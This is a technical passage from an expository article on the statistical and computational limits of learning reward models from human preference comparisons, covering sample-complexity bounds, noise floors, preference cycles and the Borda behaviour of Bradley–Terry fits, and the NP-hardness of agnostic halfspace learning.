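This saving is unlikely to help with chatbots. It disappears once $K$ exceeds about $d/\varepsilon^3$, which is a billion for $d = 1000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. A model that takes whole prompts and answers as input can receive far more different inputs than that, and hardly any of them will occur twice. If $K$ is infinite, the number of comparisons needed is at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$, and for some classes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$, the same as with noisy labels.

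To prove the lower bound, Ben-David and colleagues spread a small probability over a large number of inputs and chose each input's label in advance by flipping a slightly biased coin. Every input then has one definite label, but a learner that has not seen the input can only guess from the bias. To such a learner, a consistent person whose rule lies outside the class can look the same as someone whose answers vary.

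*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* extends the general rate to functions that are undefined on some inputs, such as a preference rule that makes a prediction only when one answer is clearly better. An undefined prediction counts as a mistake. Picking the function with the fewest training mistakes may fail for classes of such functions, but another learner, which uses no randomness, succeeds with on the order of $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, the same rate as for functions defined on every input.

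### Classes too rich for any guarantee

All these bounds grow with $d$. The "no free lunch" theorem describes what happens when $d$ is large compared with the data. In Sutherland's version, for any learner that sees at most $d/2$ comparisons, there is a distribution on which its risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though some function in the class is never wrong on that distribution. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a closely related version.

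Suppose the class can label $2m$ inputs in every possible way, and a coin toss decides each label. The learner sees at most $m$ of these inputs. On the unseen ones, which are at least half, it is wrong half the time on average, so its expected risk is at least 1/4. Some labelling must then give an expected risk of at least 1/4. Since the risk can't be more than 1, under that labelling it must exceed 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

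If $d$ is infinite, the argument works for every sample size, so no finite number of comparisons is enough for all distributions. But the bad distribution may change with the sample size so, as Sutherland notes, there need not be a single distribution on which a learner keeps failing however many comparisons it gets.

Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, studied what happens when the distribution stays fixed while the data grow. They consider this closer to practice, since any real learning problem has only one distribution. For every class they consider, including those of infinite VC dimension, some learner's expected risk eventually comes down to $L^*$ or lower on every distribution. The best guaranteed speed falls into one of four categories:

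| Class | Excess risk on a fixed distribution |
|---|---|
| Finite, with at least two functions | Falls exponentially |
| Infinite, simplest kind | Falls almost exponentially |
| Infinite, intermediate kind | Falls faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| Infinite, most complex kind | Falls to zero, but possibly more slowly than any rate named in advance |

Some classes with infinite VC dimension belong to the two middle categories. Infinite VC dimension therefore doesn't prove that a gap is permanent, which matters when such bounds appear in published claims. But the constants in these rates depend on the unknown distribution, so a developer can't use them to calculate in advance how much data will be enough.

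### Large neural networks

Neural networks seem to contradict the theory, because large ones often predict well on fresh data after training on far fewer examples than it requires. Ben-David and colleagues point out that deep networks can fit their training data almost perfectly even when the labels are random. This suggests a VC dimension at least comparable to the size of the data, which is when the no-free-lunch theorem applies. If a reward model had a VC dimension of 10 billion, the formula above would require $2.5 \cdot 10^{13}$ comparisons at $L^* = 0.25$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, or about 3,000 from every person alive.

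This is consistent with the theorem, which only shows that for each learner there is some distribution on which it fails. The proof uses labels with no pattern, and real labels usually have one. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems share much of their structure, and that neural networks tend towards functions with the same kind of structure. Among the many functions that fit the training data, training then tends to find one that also works on new data.

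For a large network, then, a developer can't use the VC bound to work out how many comparisons are needed. The explanation from shared structure doesn't give a number either, and it holds only if human preferences are among the problems that suit neural networks. That may be true of a preference for correct answers and less true of someone's unusual taste. Only data on the preferences in question can show whether they suit neural networks.

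A developer can get a smaller bound by keeping the network's features fixed and training only the weighted sum on top. With the 4,096 features of Mistral 7B, $d$ is at most 4,096 and the formula gives about 10 million comparisons. But the smaller class may have a higher $L^*$.

### The alignment dimension

A system that only has to choose a good answer may need to learn less than one that has to predict every label. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) characterises when choosing a good answer is learnable. In its setting, a reward function marks each answer to a prompt as good or bad, and the true reward function belongs to a known class $R$. A fixed language model writes $k$ answers to each prompt, and each answer is good with probability at least $\gamma$. During training, the learner sees which answers are good. On a new prompt,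 it must pick a good one from $k$ answers with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$.

The alignment dimension of $R$ is the size of the largest set of triples that $R$ shatters, where each triple consists of a prompt and two answers to it. $R$ shatters a set of triples if, for every way of choosing one answer from each triple, some function in $R$ marks all the chosen answers good and all the others bad. Hanneke, Wang and Xu proved that the task is learnable if and only if the alignment dimension is finite.

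The alignment dimension can be far smaller than the VC dimension. Suppose there are infinitely many prompts, each with two possible answers, a polite refusal and a direct reply. Every function in $R$ marks the refusals good, but the direct replies can be good or bad in any pattern. The VC dimension is therefore infinite, and no amount of data reveals which unseen replies are good. But the alignment dimension is 0, since no function marks a refusal bad.

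The learner needs no training data here. It picks the refusal if the language model has written one. Otherwise all $k$ answers are the direct reply, which is good if at least one of the answers is good. By contrast, a developer who fits a reward function to the data and picks the highest-scoring answer can fail, because the fitted function may mark an unseen bad reply as good, giving it the same score as the refusal.

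For the general case, Hanneke, Wang and Xu train a model to compare pairs in which exactly one answer is good. On a new prompt, the model compares every pair of answers and returns the one with the most wins. If it classifies all the pairs with one good answer correctly, every good answer beats every bad one, so the winner is good. The method needs $k \approx \ln(2/\varepsilon)/\gamma$ answers per prompt and, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on $\delta$, on the order of $k^2 d/\varepsilon$ training prompts, where $d$ is now the alignment dimension. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $k$ is 11 and the number of training prompts is about 12,000 times $d$. The smallest number of training prompts that would suffice is still unknown.

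Despite its name, the alignment dimension doesn't measure how far a system is from human values. The theorem covers only rewards that classify each answer as good or bad. It assumes that the true reward is in the class and that people mark each of several answers separately. Hanneke, Wang and Xu leave open the case of real-valued rewards learned from pairwise preferences, which is closer to how developers usually train reward models. The theorem also doesn't apply to someone like Ben, whose preferences no reward function can represent.

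### Measuring costs less than learning

A developer can measure the error of a trained model with far fewer comparisons than it takes to guarantee a good one. For a function $h$ chosen before the test data arrive, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the difference between its share of mistakes on $n$ fresh comparisons, $L_T(h)$, and its true risk:

$$\Pr\big[\,|L_T(h) - L(h)| \geq t\,\big] \leq 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

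Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and $t$ to 0.01 gives $n = \ln(40)/(2 \times 0.01^2)$, or about 18,400 comparisons. The class doesn't appear in the formula, so $n$ is the same for a model with two rules and one with a trillion weights. If the developer tests 100 models on the same comparisons and wants all 100 estimates to be within 0.01, $n$ rises only to about 41,500. The test comparisons must be independent, come from the distribution of interest and not have influenced training.

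Such a test, together with the training error, can give an upper bound on how much more data would help. If the learner has found the function with the fewest training mistakes, the best function in the class made at least as many on the same data. The best function doesn't depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it as well and gives a lower bound on $L^*$.

Suppose a model is wrong on 24% of its 100,000 training comparisons and 27% of 18,400 fresh ones. With 95% confidence, $L^*$ is at least 23.5% and the model's risk is at most 28%. More comparisons of the same kind could therefore lower the model's risk by at most 4.5 percentage points, whatever the VC dimension.

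A network that fits every training label gives no useful lower bound on $L^*$ in this way, so the developer has to extrapolate from how the error on fresh data falls as the training set grows. Suppose that going from 25,000 to 100,000 comparisons lowers this error from 31% to 28%. If the excess risk falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, four times the data halve it, so 3 points remain and the error will level off at 25%. If it falls in proportion to $1/n$, only 1 point remains and the error will level off at 27%. A third, larger training set would help tell these cases apart, provided the test set is large enough to measure differences of a point or less.

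## How much of the gap a richer model would remove

Once a model's error on fresh comparisons has levelled off near $L^*$, a richer model can remove only the part of that error above the noise floor. For Clara that part was 24 of 34 percentage points, but we could calculate it only because the example specified how often she slips. With real people, a developer has to estimate the noise floor from their answers. The developer also has to know what a larger model could express, because reward models of any size cannot express some preferences.

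### Completeness

Economists have the same problem with theories of human choice. A theory may predict badly because it misses a pattern, or because nobody could predict the choices from the information it uses. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, proposed a measure that separates these two cases. The completeness of a theory is the share of the predictable variation in people's choices that it captures:

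$$\text{completeness} = \frac{L_{\text{naive}} - L^*}{L_{\text{naive}} - L_0}.$$

Here $L_{\text{naive}}$ is the error of a simple rule, such as guessing at random. A completeness of 0 means the theory does no better than the simple rule, and a completeness of 1 means it reaches the noise floor. Guessing is wrong on half of Clara's choices, so her two-rule class has a completeness of $(0.50 - 0.34)/(0.50 - 0.10) = 0.4$. A richer class could remove the other 60% of the gap between guessing and the noise floor.

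Fudenberg and colleagues estimated the noise floor with a lookup table. For each distinct input in new data, the table predicts the average answer to that input in the training data. The table can represent any function of the input, so its error comes close to $L_0$ when the training data has enough answers per input.

They first applied the measure to lotteries. In an experiment in Zurich, 179 students looked at 50 lotteries with two possible prizes each and stated what certain payment they considered as good as the lottery. This produced 8,906 answers. An earlier version of the paper, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, reports these results:

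| Prediction rule | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the lottery (naive) | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility theory | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Cumulative prospect theory assumes that people distort probabilities and treat gains differently from losses. The 2021 version of the paper puts the theory's completeness at 92%. The theory's error was 67.38, and no function of the prizes and probabilities could reduce that by much more than 2. Better inputs helped more. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the students into three groups by their answers to five of the lotteries, the lookup table's error fell to 55.45, although they measured this on a different selection of students and lotteries.

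The second application gave a very different result. Online participants made up strings of eight coin flips meant to look random, and the models predicted the eighth flip from the first seven. After excluding careless participants, Fudenberg and colleagues had 21,975 strings from 471 people, or about 170 for each of the 128 possible sequences of seven flips. Always predicting a 50% chance of heads gives a squared error of 0.25. The best existing theory, in which people avoid repeating recent results, lowered this to 0.2492, and the lookup table lowered it to 0.2441, so the theory is 14% complete. (The introduction to the 2019 version gives 24%, but its own table and the 2021 version both give 14%.) The figure is rough because the standard error of each error estimate is about 0.0007, almost as large as the theory's improvement.

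A simple table that used only the number of heads in the first seven flips achieved 59% of the possible improvement, much more than the theory of coin flips did. So that theory missed much of the possible improvement even though its error was only 0.005 above the noise floor, while prospect theory missed little despite its large error.

Completeness also depends on which inputs people see. Fudenberg and colleagues tested the Poisson cognitive hierarchy model, a theory of how people play unfamiliar games. It was 68% complete on games in which no action was always worse than another, and 97% complete on games in which one action was much better than the rest against a random opponent. Similarly, a preference model could be nearly complete on easy comparisons and far from complete on hard ones.

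Lookup tables don't work for chatbots, because the same prompt and answers hardly ever recur. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes comparing the theory with a flexible machine learning algorithm instead. Studies that made this comparison found existing theories nearly complete for lotteries with three outcomes and for average cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But the algorithm may miss patterns too, which leaves its error above the noise floor and makes the theory look more complete than it is.

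A theory can also reach high completeness by allowing every possible function, but a richer class takes more data to learn. In *Theory as Data Compression*, Cueva (2026) therefore measures flexibility separately, by how well a theory could fit all the datasets that might have come up. Two theories of risky choice received penalties of 1.88 and 5.12 although each has two parameters, so counting parameters would have hidden a large difference. Cueva also defines a version of completeness for the logarithmic loss, which developers use to train reward models.

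### Estimating the noise floor from repeated labels

A developer can ask several people to judge the same comparison. Suppose 70% of the population prefers answer A, so that the best prediction is wrong 30% of the time. The obvious estimate of this 30% is the share of annotators who end up in the minority. With one annotator, the estimate is always zero. With three, it is zero when they all agree, which happens 37% of the time, and one third otherwise, so it averages 21%. With five, the average rises to 25%, still below the true 30%.

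The estimate is too low because it treats whichever answer got more votes in the sample as the best prediction. The bias is worst when people are evenly split. With three annotators, the estimate then averages 0.25, half the true value of 0.5.

There is a way to use just two labels per comparison without this bias. Let $D$ be the rate at which two randomly chosen people disagree. If a share $p$ of people prefers A, two people disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and the observed rate of disagreement estimates the average of this correctly. The noise floor must then satisfy

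$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2D}}{2} \;\leq\; L_0 \;\leq\; D.$$

The lower limit applies if every comparison is equally uncertain, and the upper limit applies if some comparisons split people evenly and the rest are unanimous. The earlier estimates of 20% and 32%, for participants who repeated their own judgments, are these two limits for $D = 0.32$. Collecting more labels per comparison narrows the range because it shows how the disagreement is distributed.

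*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) shows how wide the range can be in practice. GoEmotions is a dataset of texts that people labelled with emotions, with an average of 3.4 annotators per text. Inoshita grouped the emotions into seven classes and estimated how often the best possible classifier would disagree with a random annotator. The estimate was 25.8% using raw vote shares and 39.1% using a method that corrects for the small number of votes. An existing classifier was wrong 38.8% of the time, so it could improve by 13 percentage points according to the first estimate and not at all according to the second.

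To make the estimate more cautious, Inoshita then estimated the floor from some annotators and tested the classifier on the others, so that the same chance votes would not affect both. Inoshita also treated some of the disagreement as careless labelling. This lowered the floor to 15.0%, or 39% of the classifier's error. After varying the settings further, Inoshita concluded only that at least about a third of the error is unavoidable. The estimates differed by about 5 percentage points for a dataset with 8.5 annotators per text, compared with 10 for GoEmotions sorted into four classes.

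A larger network didn't help on GoEmotions. ModernBERT-large was wrong 38.6% of the time, and two smaller networks were wrong 38.2% and 38.8%. But all three networks are small by current standards, so this is weak evidence about what a frontier model could do.

The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* was wrong on 27.2% of comparisons. The noise floor is somewhere between 15% and 26%, an estimate based on only 46 repeated judgments. The model is therefore between 66% and 95% complete, meaning that it achieved that share of the possible improvement over guessing. The existing reward models in that study had an average error of 41.2% and were between 25% and 37% complete. It is unclear whether a still better model could remove much more of the error.

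### What a larger network can express

The usual argument that a richer model can close the gap relies on universal approximation. In the version that Liang cites, a neural network with one intermediate layer can come as close as desired to any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, if the layer has enough neurons. The theorem doesn't specify how many neurons are enough or guarantee that training will find the right weights.

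For a reward model, this means a large enough network can match any continuous score function. If every score is within $\eta$ of its ideal value, every difference between two scores is within $2\eta$ of its ideal value, and the logistic loss is at most $2\eta$ above that of the ideal scores. But the text must first be turned into numbers, and if two answers get the same numbers, no network using those numbers can score the answers differently.

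Size alone therefore brings $L^*$ down to the lowest risk of any score function, which we can call $L_{\text{score}}$. It doesn't necessarily bring it down to the noise floor. The approximation error splits accordingly:

$$L^* - L_0 = \underbrace{(L^* - L_{\text{score}})}_{\text{falls with size}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{score}} - L_0)}_{\text{cost of using one score}}.$$

### What a cycle costs

Ben's preferences formed a cycle that no set of scores could match. A population can also produce a cycle, even if every member is consistent. Suppose a third of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

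Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use this cycle to show why scores fail. To predict a probability of 2/3, the Bradley–Terry model needs a score difference of $\log 2$. It would need that difference three times, from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, making a total of $3\log 2 \approx 2.08$. But the three differences always add up to zero:

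$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0.$$

A model that treats each pair separately would predict the majority's choice and be wrong 1/3 of the time. A ranking must contradict the majority on at least one pair. The ranking A, B, C is wrong 1/3 of the time on A–B and B–C, and 2/3 of the time on A–C. If the three pairs come up equally often, its average error is 4/9. No ranking does better, and rankings that contradict the majority on two pairs have an average error of 5/9.

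For the logistic loss, the best scores are all equal. The cycle is symmetric across the three answers and the loss is convex, so replacing each score with the average of the three never increases the loss. Equal scores predict 50% for every pair, which gives a loss of $\log 2 = 0.693$ nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Predicting the true probabilities of 2/3 would give a loss of 0.637 nats, which is 0.057 nats per pair lower.

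| | Share of wrong predictions | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| Best possible scores | 4/9 | 0.693 |
| Noise floor | 1/3 | 0.637 |
| Completeness of the best scores | 33% | 0% |

A developer who minimises the logistic loss would in fact learn nothing from this population, even with unlimited data and an unlimited network.

There is a limit to how much a single score can cost if every person is consistent and random people label the comparisons. Pick one person at random and use that person's ranking to predict everyone's choices. On a comparison where the minority makes up a share $m$ of the population, the person picked and the person labelling disagree with probability $2m(1-m)$. The noise floor on that comparison is $m$, so the excess error is

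$$2m(1-m) - m = m(1-2m) \leq \tfrac{1}{8}.$$

The best score function is at least as good as the ranking of a randomly picked person. Using one score therefore adds at most 12.5 percentage points to the share of wrong predictions, no matter how many people or answers there are. In the cycle, $m = 1/3$ and the bound is 1/9, which is exactly the difference between 4/9 and 1/3. The bound doesn't apply to people like Ben, whose own preferences are cyclic and for whom a single score adds 33 points. It also doesn't guarantee that training on the logistic loss will find the best ranking.

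### Embedding loss and agreement cost

In practice, a reward model usually computes its score from an embedding, the list of numbers that a language model produces for a prompt and an answer. Dong and colleagues split the excess loss of such a model into a part due to the embedding and a part due to the single score. Let $p$ be the share of people who prefer the first answer in a pair. Let $p_\phi$ be the average of $p$ over all pairs that the embedding $\phi$ cannot distinguish from this one. Write $\Delta r$ for the difference between the two scores. Then, for the logistic loss,

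$$L(r) - L_0 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_\phi)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_\phi \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the extra loss from predicting the probability $q$ when the true probability is $p$. The embedding loss comes from treating different answers as the same. The agreement cost comes from preferences that the embedding can distinguish but the scores don't match. For the best scores, the agreement cost measures how far these preferences are from fitting any single score. The split is exact because pairs that the embedding confuses get the same scores, so only their average preference affects the agreement cost.

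In the cycle, the two parts are as follows, in nats per pair:

| What the embedding distinguishes | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| B from the other two | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| All three answers | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

In the second row, A beats B with probability 2/3 and C beats B with probability 1/3. The embedding does not distinguish A from C, so these probabilities average to 1/2 and the averaged preferences contain no cycle. If the embedding distinguishes all three answers, the embedding loss disappears and the whole loss becomes agreement cost.

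Dong and colleagues measured both parts on synthetic data and three real datasets: Jester (people's ratings of jokes), Sushi (people's rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbot answers). They turned the ratings and rankings into pairwise preferences, embedded the texts with small pretrained language models and varied the number of embedding dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

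### Why a finer representation shouldn't raise the loss

The conclusion doesn't hold for the lowest attainable loss. Suppose a finer embedding keeps every distinction that a coarser one makes and adds new ones. Every score function available with the coarser embedding is still available, so the lowest attainable loss can't go up. The agreement cost of the best scores may rise, but the embedding loss must fall by at least as much, as it does in the cycle.

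Dong and colleagues prove that two lower bounds move in opposite directions. This is compatible with a total loss that never rises, because the true loss may be well above either bound. For the cycle, their bound on the agreement cost is 0.012 nats, while the true cost in their setting is 0.038. The true cost is 0.038 rather than 0.057 because their setting includes comparisons of an answer with itself. Their combined bound subtracts the embedding error, so it is lowest for coarse embeddings, but this only means that the bound is weaker for them.

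Their theorem also covers only scores that are never more confident than the average preferences that the embedding reveals. This restriction changes with the embedding and can make a finer one look worse. Suppose 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and people are evenly split between A and C:

| Embedding and permitted scores | Lowest logistic loss |
|---|---|
| B and C look the same | 0.680 |
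| All three differ, restricted scores | 0.693 |
| All three differ, any scores | 0.675 |

The even split forces the restricted scores of A and C to be equal, and the best choice is then to make all three scores equal. A developer has no reason to accept this restriction, and without it the finer embedding is better.

Incomplete fitting is the most likely explanation for the minimum in the experiments. Dong and colleagues gave each group of indistinguishable answers one score and fitted the scores by gradient descent, with steps that shrank over time. If the scores start out equal, the initial total loss is the same for every embedding. As the groups become smaller, each score affects fewer pairs and so moves more slowly. Scores for coarse groups reach their best values but can't express much, while scores for very fine groups may still be close to where they started when training stops, so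 the total would be lowest in between. A simple way to check this would be to start the fine model from the coarse model's fitted scores and see whether the loss still ends up higher.

The experiments also covered direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. The chatbot's probabilities define one implicit score per answer, so the same decomposition applies. But Dong and colleagues kept the chatbot fixed and only averaged its implicit scores within each group. The minimum for DPO therefore applies only to that chatbot's scores, and better scores may have existed at every size.

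Overfitting is a less likely explanation, because the scores were fitted and evaluated on the same data. It could still produce a real minimum for a developer who tests on fresh comparisons, since a finer representation needs more data. In that case more comparisons would help, and a coarser representation would only compensate for having too few.

The decomposition still helps a developer decide what to improve. If most of the excess loss is embedding loss, a better representation can reduce it. If most of it is agreement cost, and the scores are well fitted, the developer has to change the form of the output or add information about who is answering.

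### What the scores mean in a mixed population

When people disagree, a reward model has to combine their preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Bradley–Terry fit does this. With unlimited data and no restriction on the scores it can assign, the fit ranks the answers to a prompt by how often each beats a randomly drawn alternative. This win rate is the Borda score, which comes from an 18th-century voting rule.

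The proof is short. At the minimum of the logistic loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which means that every answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\Pr(y \text{ preferred to } y')\big].$$

The left side rises with the score $r(y)$, so an answer with a higher win rate must have a higher score.

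This ranking can go against a majority even when there is no cycle. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. If the three pairs come up equally often, the fit gives:

| Answer | Win rate against the other two | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 20% | 0 |

B gets the highest score although 60% of people prefer A to everything else. The ranking A, B, C would be wrong on 26.7% of comparisons, which is the noise floor, while the fitted ranking is wrong on 33.3%. A larger network would not correct this, because the scores already minimise the logistic loss. The extra error arises because the model is trained on logistic loss but evaluated on the share of comparisons it gets wrong.

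Whether B is the wrong answer depends on the target. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable answers over ones that a narrow majority loves and others dislike. Here nobody ranks B last, while 40% of people rank A last. Critics reply that the rule rewards bland answers.

The result also depends on which answers people compare. Without C, the fit would put A above B. Adding C, which nobody likes best, reverses the order because B always beats C and A doesn't. Adding many paraphrases of C would increase B's lead. Halpern and colleagues consider such near-duplicates especially common here, because language models often produce the same answer in slightly different words.

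Some developers replace the individual labels with the majority's choice before fitting. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fit then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which is called the Copeland rule. A wins both of its contests and comes first. So this step, which looks like routine data cleaning, can determine which answer a chatbot learns to give.

### Models without a single score

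A developer can avoid the extra error from a single score by training a model that takes both answers as input and predicts which one people prefer. In the cycle, such a model can predict 2/3 for each pair and reach the noise floor of 1/3. Universal approximation then applies to the preference probabilities themselves, so a large enough network can closely approximate any continuous pattern of preferences, cyclic or not.

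The developer still needs a way to choose an answer, since a cycle has no best one. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, treats the choice as a game between two chatbots. Each produces an answer, and the one whose answer people prefer wins. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* defines the goal as a policy $\pi^*$, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each answer, which does at least as well as its opponent against every other policy $\pi$:

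$$\Pr[\pi^* \text{ beats } \pi] \geq \Pr[\pi \text{ beats } \pi^*].$$

In the cycle, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. Against an opponent who always answers A, this policy wins with probability 1/2 when it also answers A, 1/3 when it answers B and 2/3 when it answers C, for an average of 1/2. The average is the same against an opponent who always answers B or always answers C. A chatbot that always gives one answer loses two thirds of the time to an opponent who always gives the answer that usually beats it.

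Halpern and colleagues credit this approach with optimal guarantees for people's welfare, but it can still treat a minority badly. In the example with 60% and 40%, the solution is always to answer A, because 60% of people prefer A to both alternatives. The minority then always gets its least favourite answer, whereas the Borda rule would have chosen B. Dropping the single score removes the limit on what the model can express, but the developer must still decide how to weigh people against each other.

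The noise floor also remains. In the cycle, a model of pairwise preferences lowers the share of wrong predictions from 4/9 to 1/3. Adding the respondent's group as an input would lower the share to zero. Each of the three groups ranks the answers consistently, so a separate score for each answer in each group predicts every choice correctly.

Anonymous comparisons may not show whether such groups exist. Suppose half the population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In another population, all six rankings are equally common. Both populations are evenly split on every pair, so no number of anonymous comparisons could distinguish them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices cannot in general identify the mixture of preferences, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three answers. Here such rankings would quickly distinguish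 the two populations, because everyone in the first puts B in the middle.

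## When the best fit exists but no fast algorithm finds it

A developer may have enough comparisons to identify a nearly best function but be unable to find it because the search takes too long. The optimal learner of Mathiasen and colleagues, for example, works with a cube that has $2^n$ corners for $n$ comparisons. The computational gap is the extra risk that remains even with the best fast algorithm.

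"Fast" here means efficient as defined in *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz, 2014). An agnostic learner's running time must grow at most polynomially with the number of features $d$, with $1/\varepsilon$ and with $1/\delta$, which allows $d^3$ but not $2^d$. The function it returns must also be quick to evaluate. Otherwise, a learner could return the raw data with an instruction to look for the best function only when someone asks for a prediction.

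### From a perfect fit to 1% misfit

Dora's choices depend on 10,000 yes-or-no features of a comparison, such as "answer A cites a source" or "answer B contains an apology". Each feature has a weight, and she prefers A when the weights of the features that are present add up to more than a threshold. Learning theorists call this kind of rule a halfspace, because it divides the space of inputs in two along a flat boundary.

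If Dora never departs from her rule, each comparison gives a linear condition on the weights. For example, if only features 3 and 17 are present and she chooses A, then $w_3 + w_{17} > t$. Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, can find in polynomial time weights that satisfy all the conditions. These weights may differ from Dora's, but if they are fitted to about $d/\varepsilon$ comparisons (1 million here, ignoring constants), they mispredict about 1% of her new choices.

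Now suppose 1% of the labels depart from the rule. Theorists call such labels corrupted by an adversary, which only means they don't assume the exceptions are random. Dora might, for example, judge a few medical questions by a different rule. Her original weights still have a risk of 1%, so $L^*$ is at most 1%. By the earlier formula, about 2 million comparisons are enough to come within one percentage point of the best rule.

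The conditions on the weights now almost certainly contradict each other, so linear programming finds no solution. It would work again if the developer could delete the roughly 20,000 exceptions, but the number of ways to choose 20,000 comparisons out of 2 million has more than 48,000 digits. With a single feature, such as the difference in length, the developer could try every cut-off. With many features, finding the weighted-sum rule that makes the fewest mistakes is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it could be used to quickly solve every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, an assumption they write as P ≠ NP.

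### Learners that must return a weighted-sum rule

A developer doesn't need the best rule and would be happy with one that is wrong on 3% of Dora's choices. For a long time, NP-hardness results didn't rule out finding such a rule quickly. The strongest early result showed only that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 84/85 of the best rule's accuracy, which for Dora means about 98% correct.

Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues (2006) ruled this out in *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces* by proving that even if some weighted-sum rule is right on 99% of the comparisons, it is NP-hard to find one that is right on 51%. The same holds with any percentage below 100 in place of 99 and any percentage above 50 in place of 51. Reaching 50% is easy, because a learner can take any boundary and choose the better of the two ways to label its sides. Their proof converts systems of linear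 equations into labelled examples. In these systems, one solution satisfies almost all the equations, but it is hard to find a solution that satisfies even a few percent. Guruswami and Raghavendra independently proved the same result, and their version also covers yes-or-no features like Dora's.

The problem remains hard even for a simpler preference. Suppose Dora prefers A exactly when it meets every item on a checklist, except in 1% of comparisons. The checklist is a special case of a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 for each item and a threshold just below the number of items. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2009) proves that it is NP-hard to find any weighted-sum rule that is right on 51% of the comparisons. The result covers common methods such as the perceptron and support vector machines when they return such rules. It applies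 only to long checklists, because if there were only three items, a computer could try all 167 billion sets of three features.

A learner with somewhat more freedom faces the same obstacle. In *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds*, Bhattacharyya, Ghoshal and Saket (2017) let the learner give weights to combinations of features, such as "A cites a source and B doesn't", with a fixed limit on the number of features in each combination. Finding such a rule that is right on 51% of cases is NP-hard for every limit.

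### Learners that may return anything

None of these results applies to a developer who trains a neural network, because the network need not be a weighted-sum rule or a polynomial. NP-hardness proofs typically use the learner to decide whether any function in the class fits a dataset. An improper learner, which may output a function outside the class, can fit the data even when no function in the class does, so its success doesn't show that one does. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite a result of Applebaum, Barak and Xiao that proving NP-hardness for improper learners would require a major advance in complexity theory. Theorists therefore rely on stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP.

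Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz found a way to use such assumptions. Their argument compares a dataset in which a weighted-sum rule fits almost all the labels with one in which every label is a coin flip. A good learner predicts held-out labels better than chance on the first dataset, but no learner can do so on the second. Any fast learner, whatever kind of function it returns, therefore gives a fast test for telling the two datasets apart, so if no fast test exists, no fast learner does either.

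Their assumption about which datasets are indistinguishable was too strong, and other researchers refuted it about a year later. Daniely (2016), in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, replaced it with an assumption about a better-studied problem called random K-XOR. An instance is a list of equations, each stating whether the number of "yes" values among $K$ variables is odd or even. If the list is long and the equations are random, every assignment of values satisfies about half of them. If some assignment satisfies all the equations, Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for linear equations, finds it quickly. But if the best assignment satisfies only 99% of them, the known fast algorithms can't distinguish the list from a random one unless the list is very long. Daniely assumed that no fast algorithm can distinguish the two for lists up to a certain length.

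Under this assumption, no fast learner can guarantee an error noticeably below 50% on data like Dora's, even if the best weighted-sum rule is wrong on only 1% of comparisons. The same is true for any other fixed error rate above zero. It follows that no fast algorithm can guarantee an error within a constant factor of the best rule's. If one guaranteed at most ten times the best rule's error, for example, it would be wrong on at most 10% of Dora's choices, which is far better than chance. The best fast algorithms that Daniely cites beat chance only if the best rule's error is at most about $(\log d)/d$, or 0.09% for 10,000 features.

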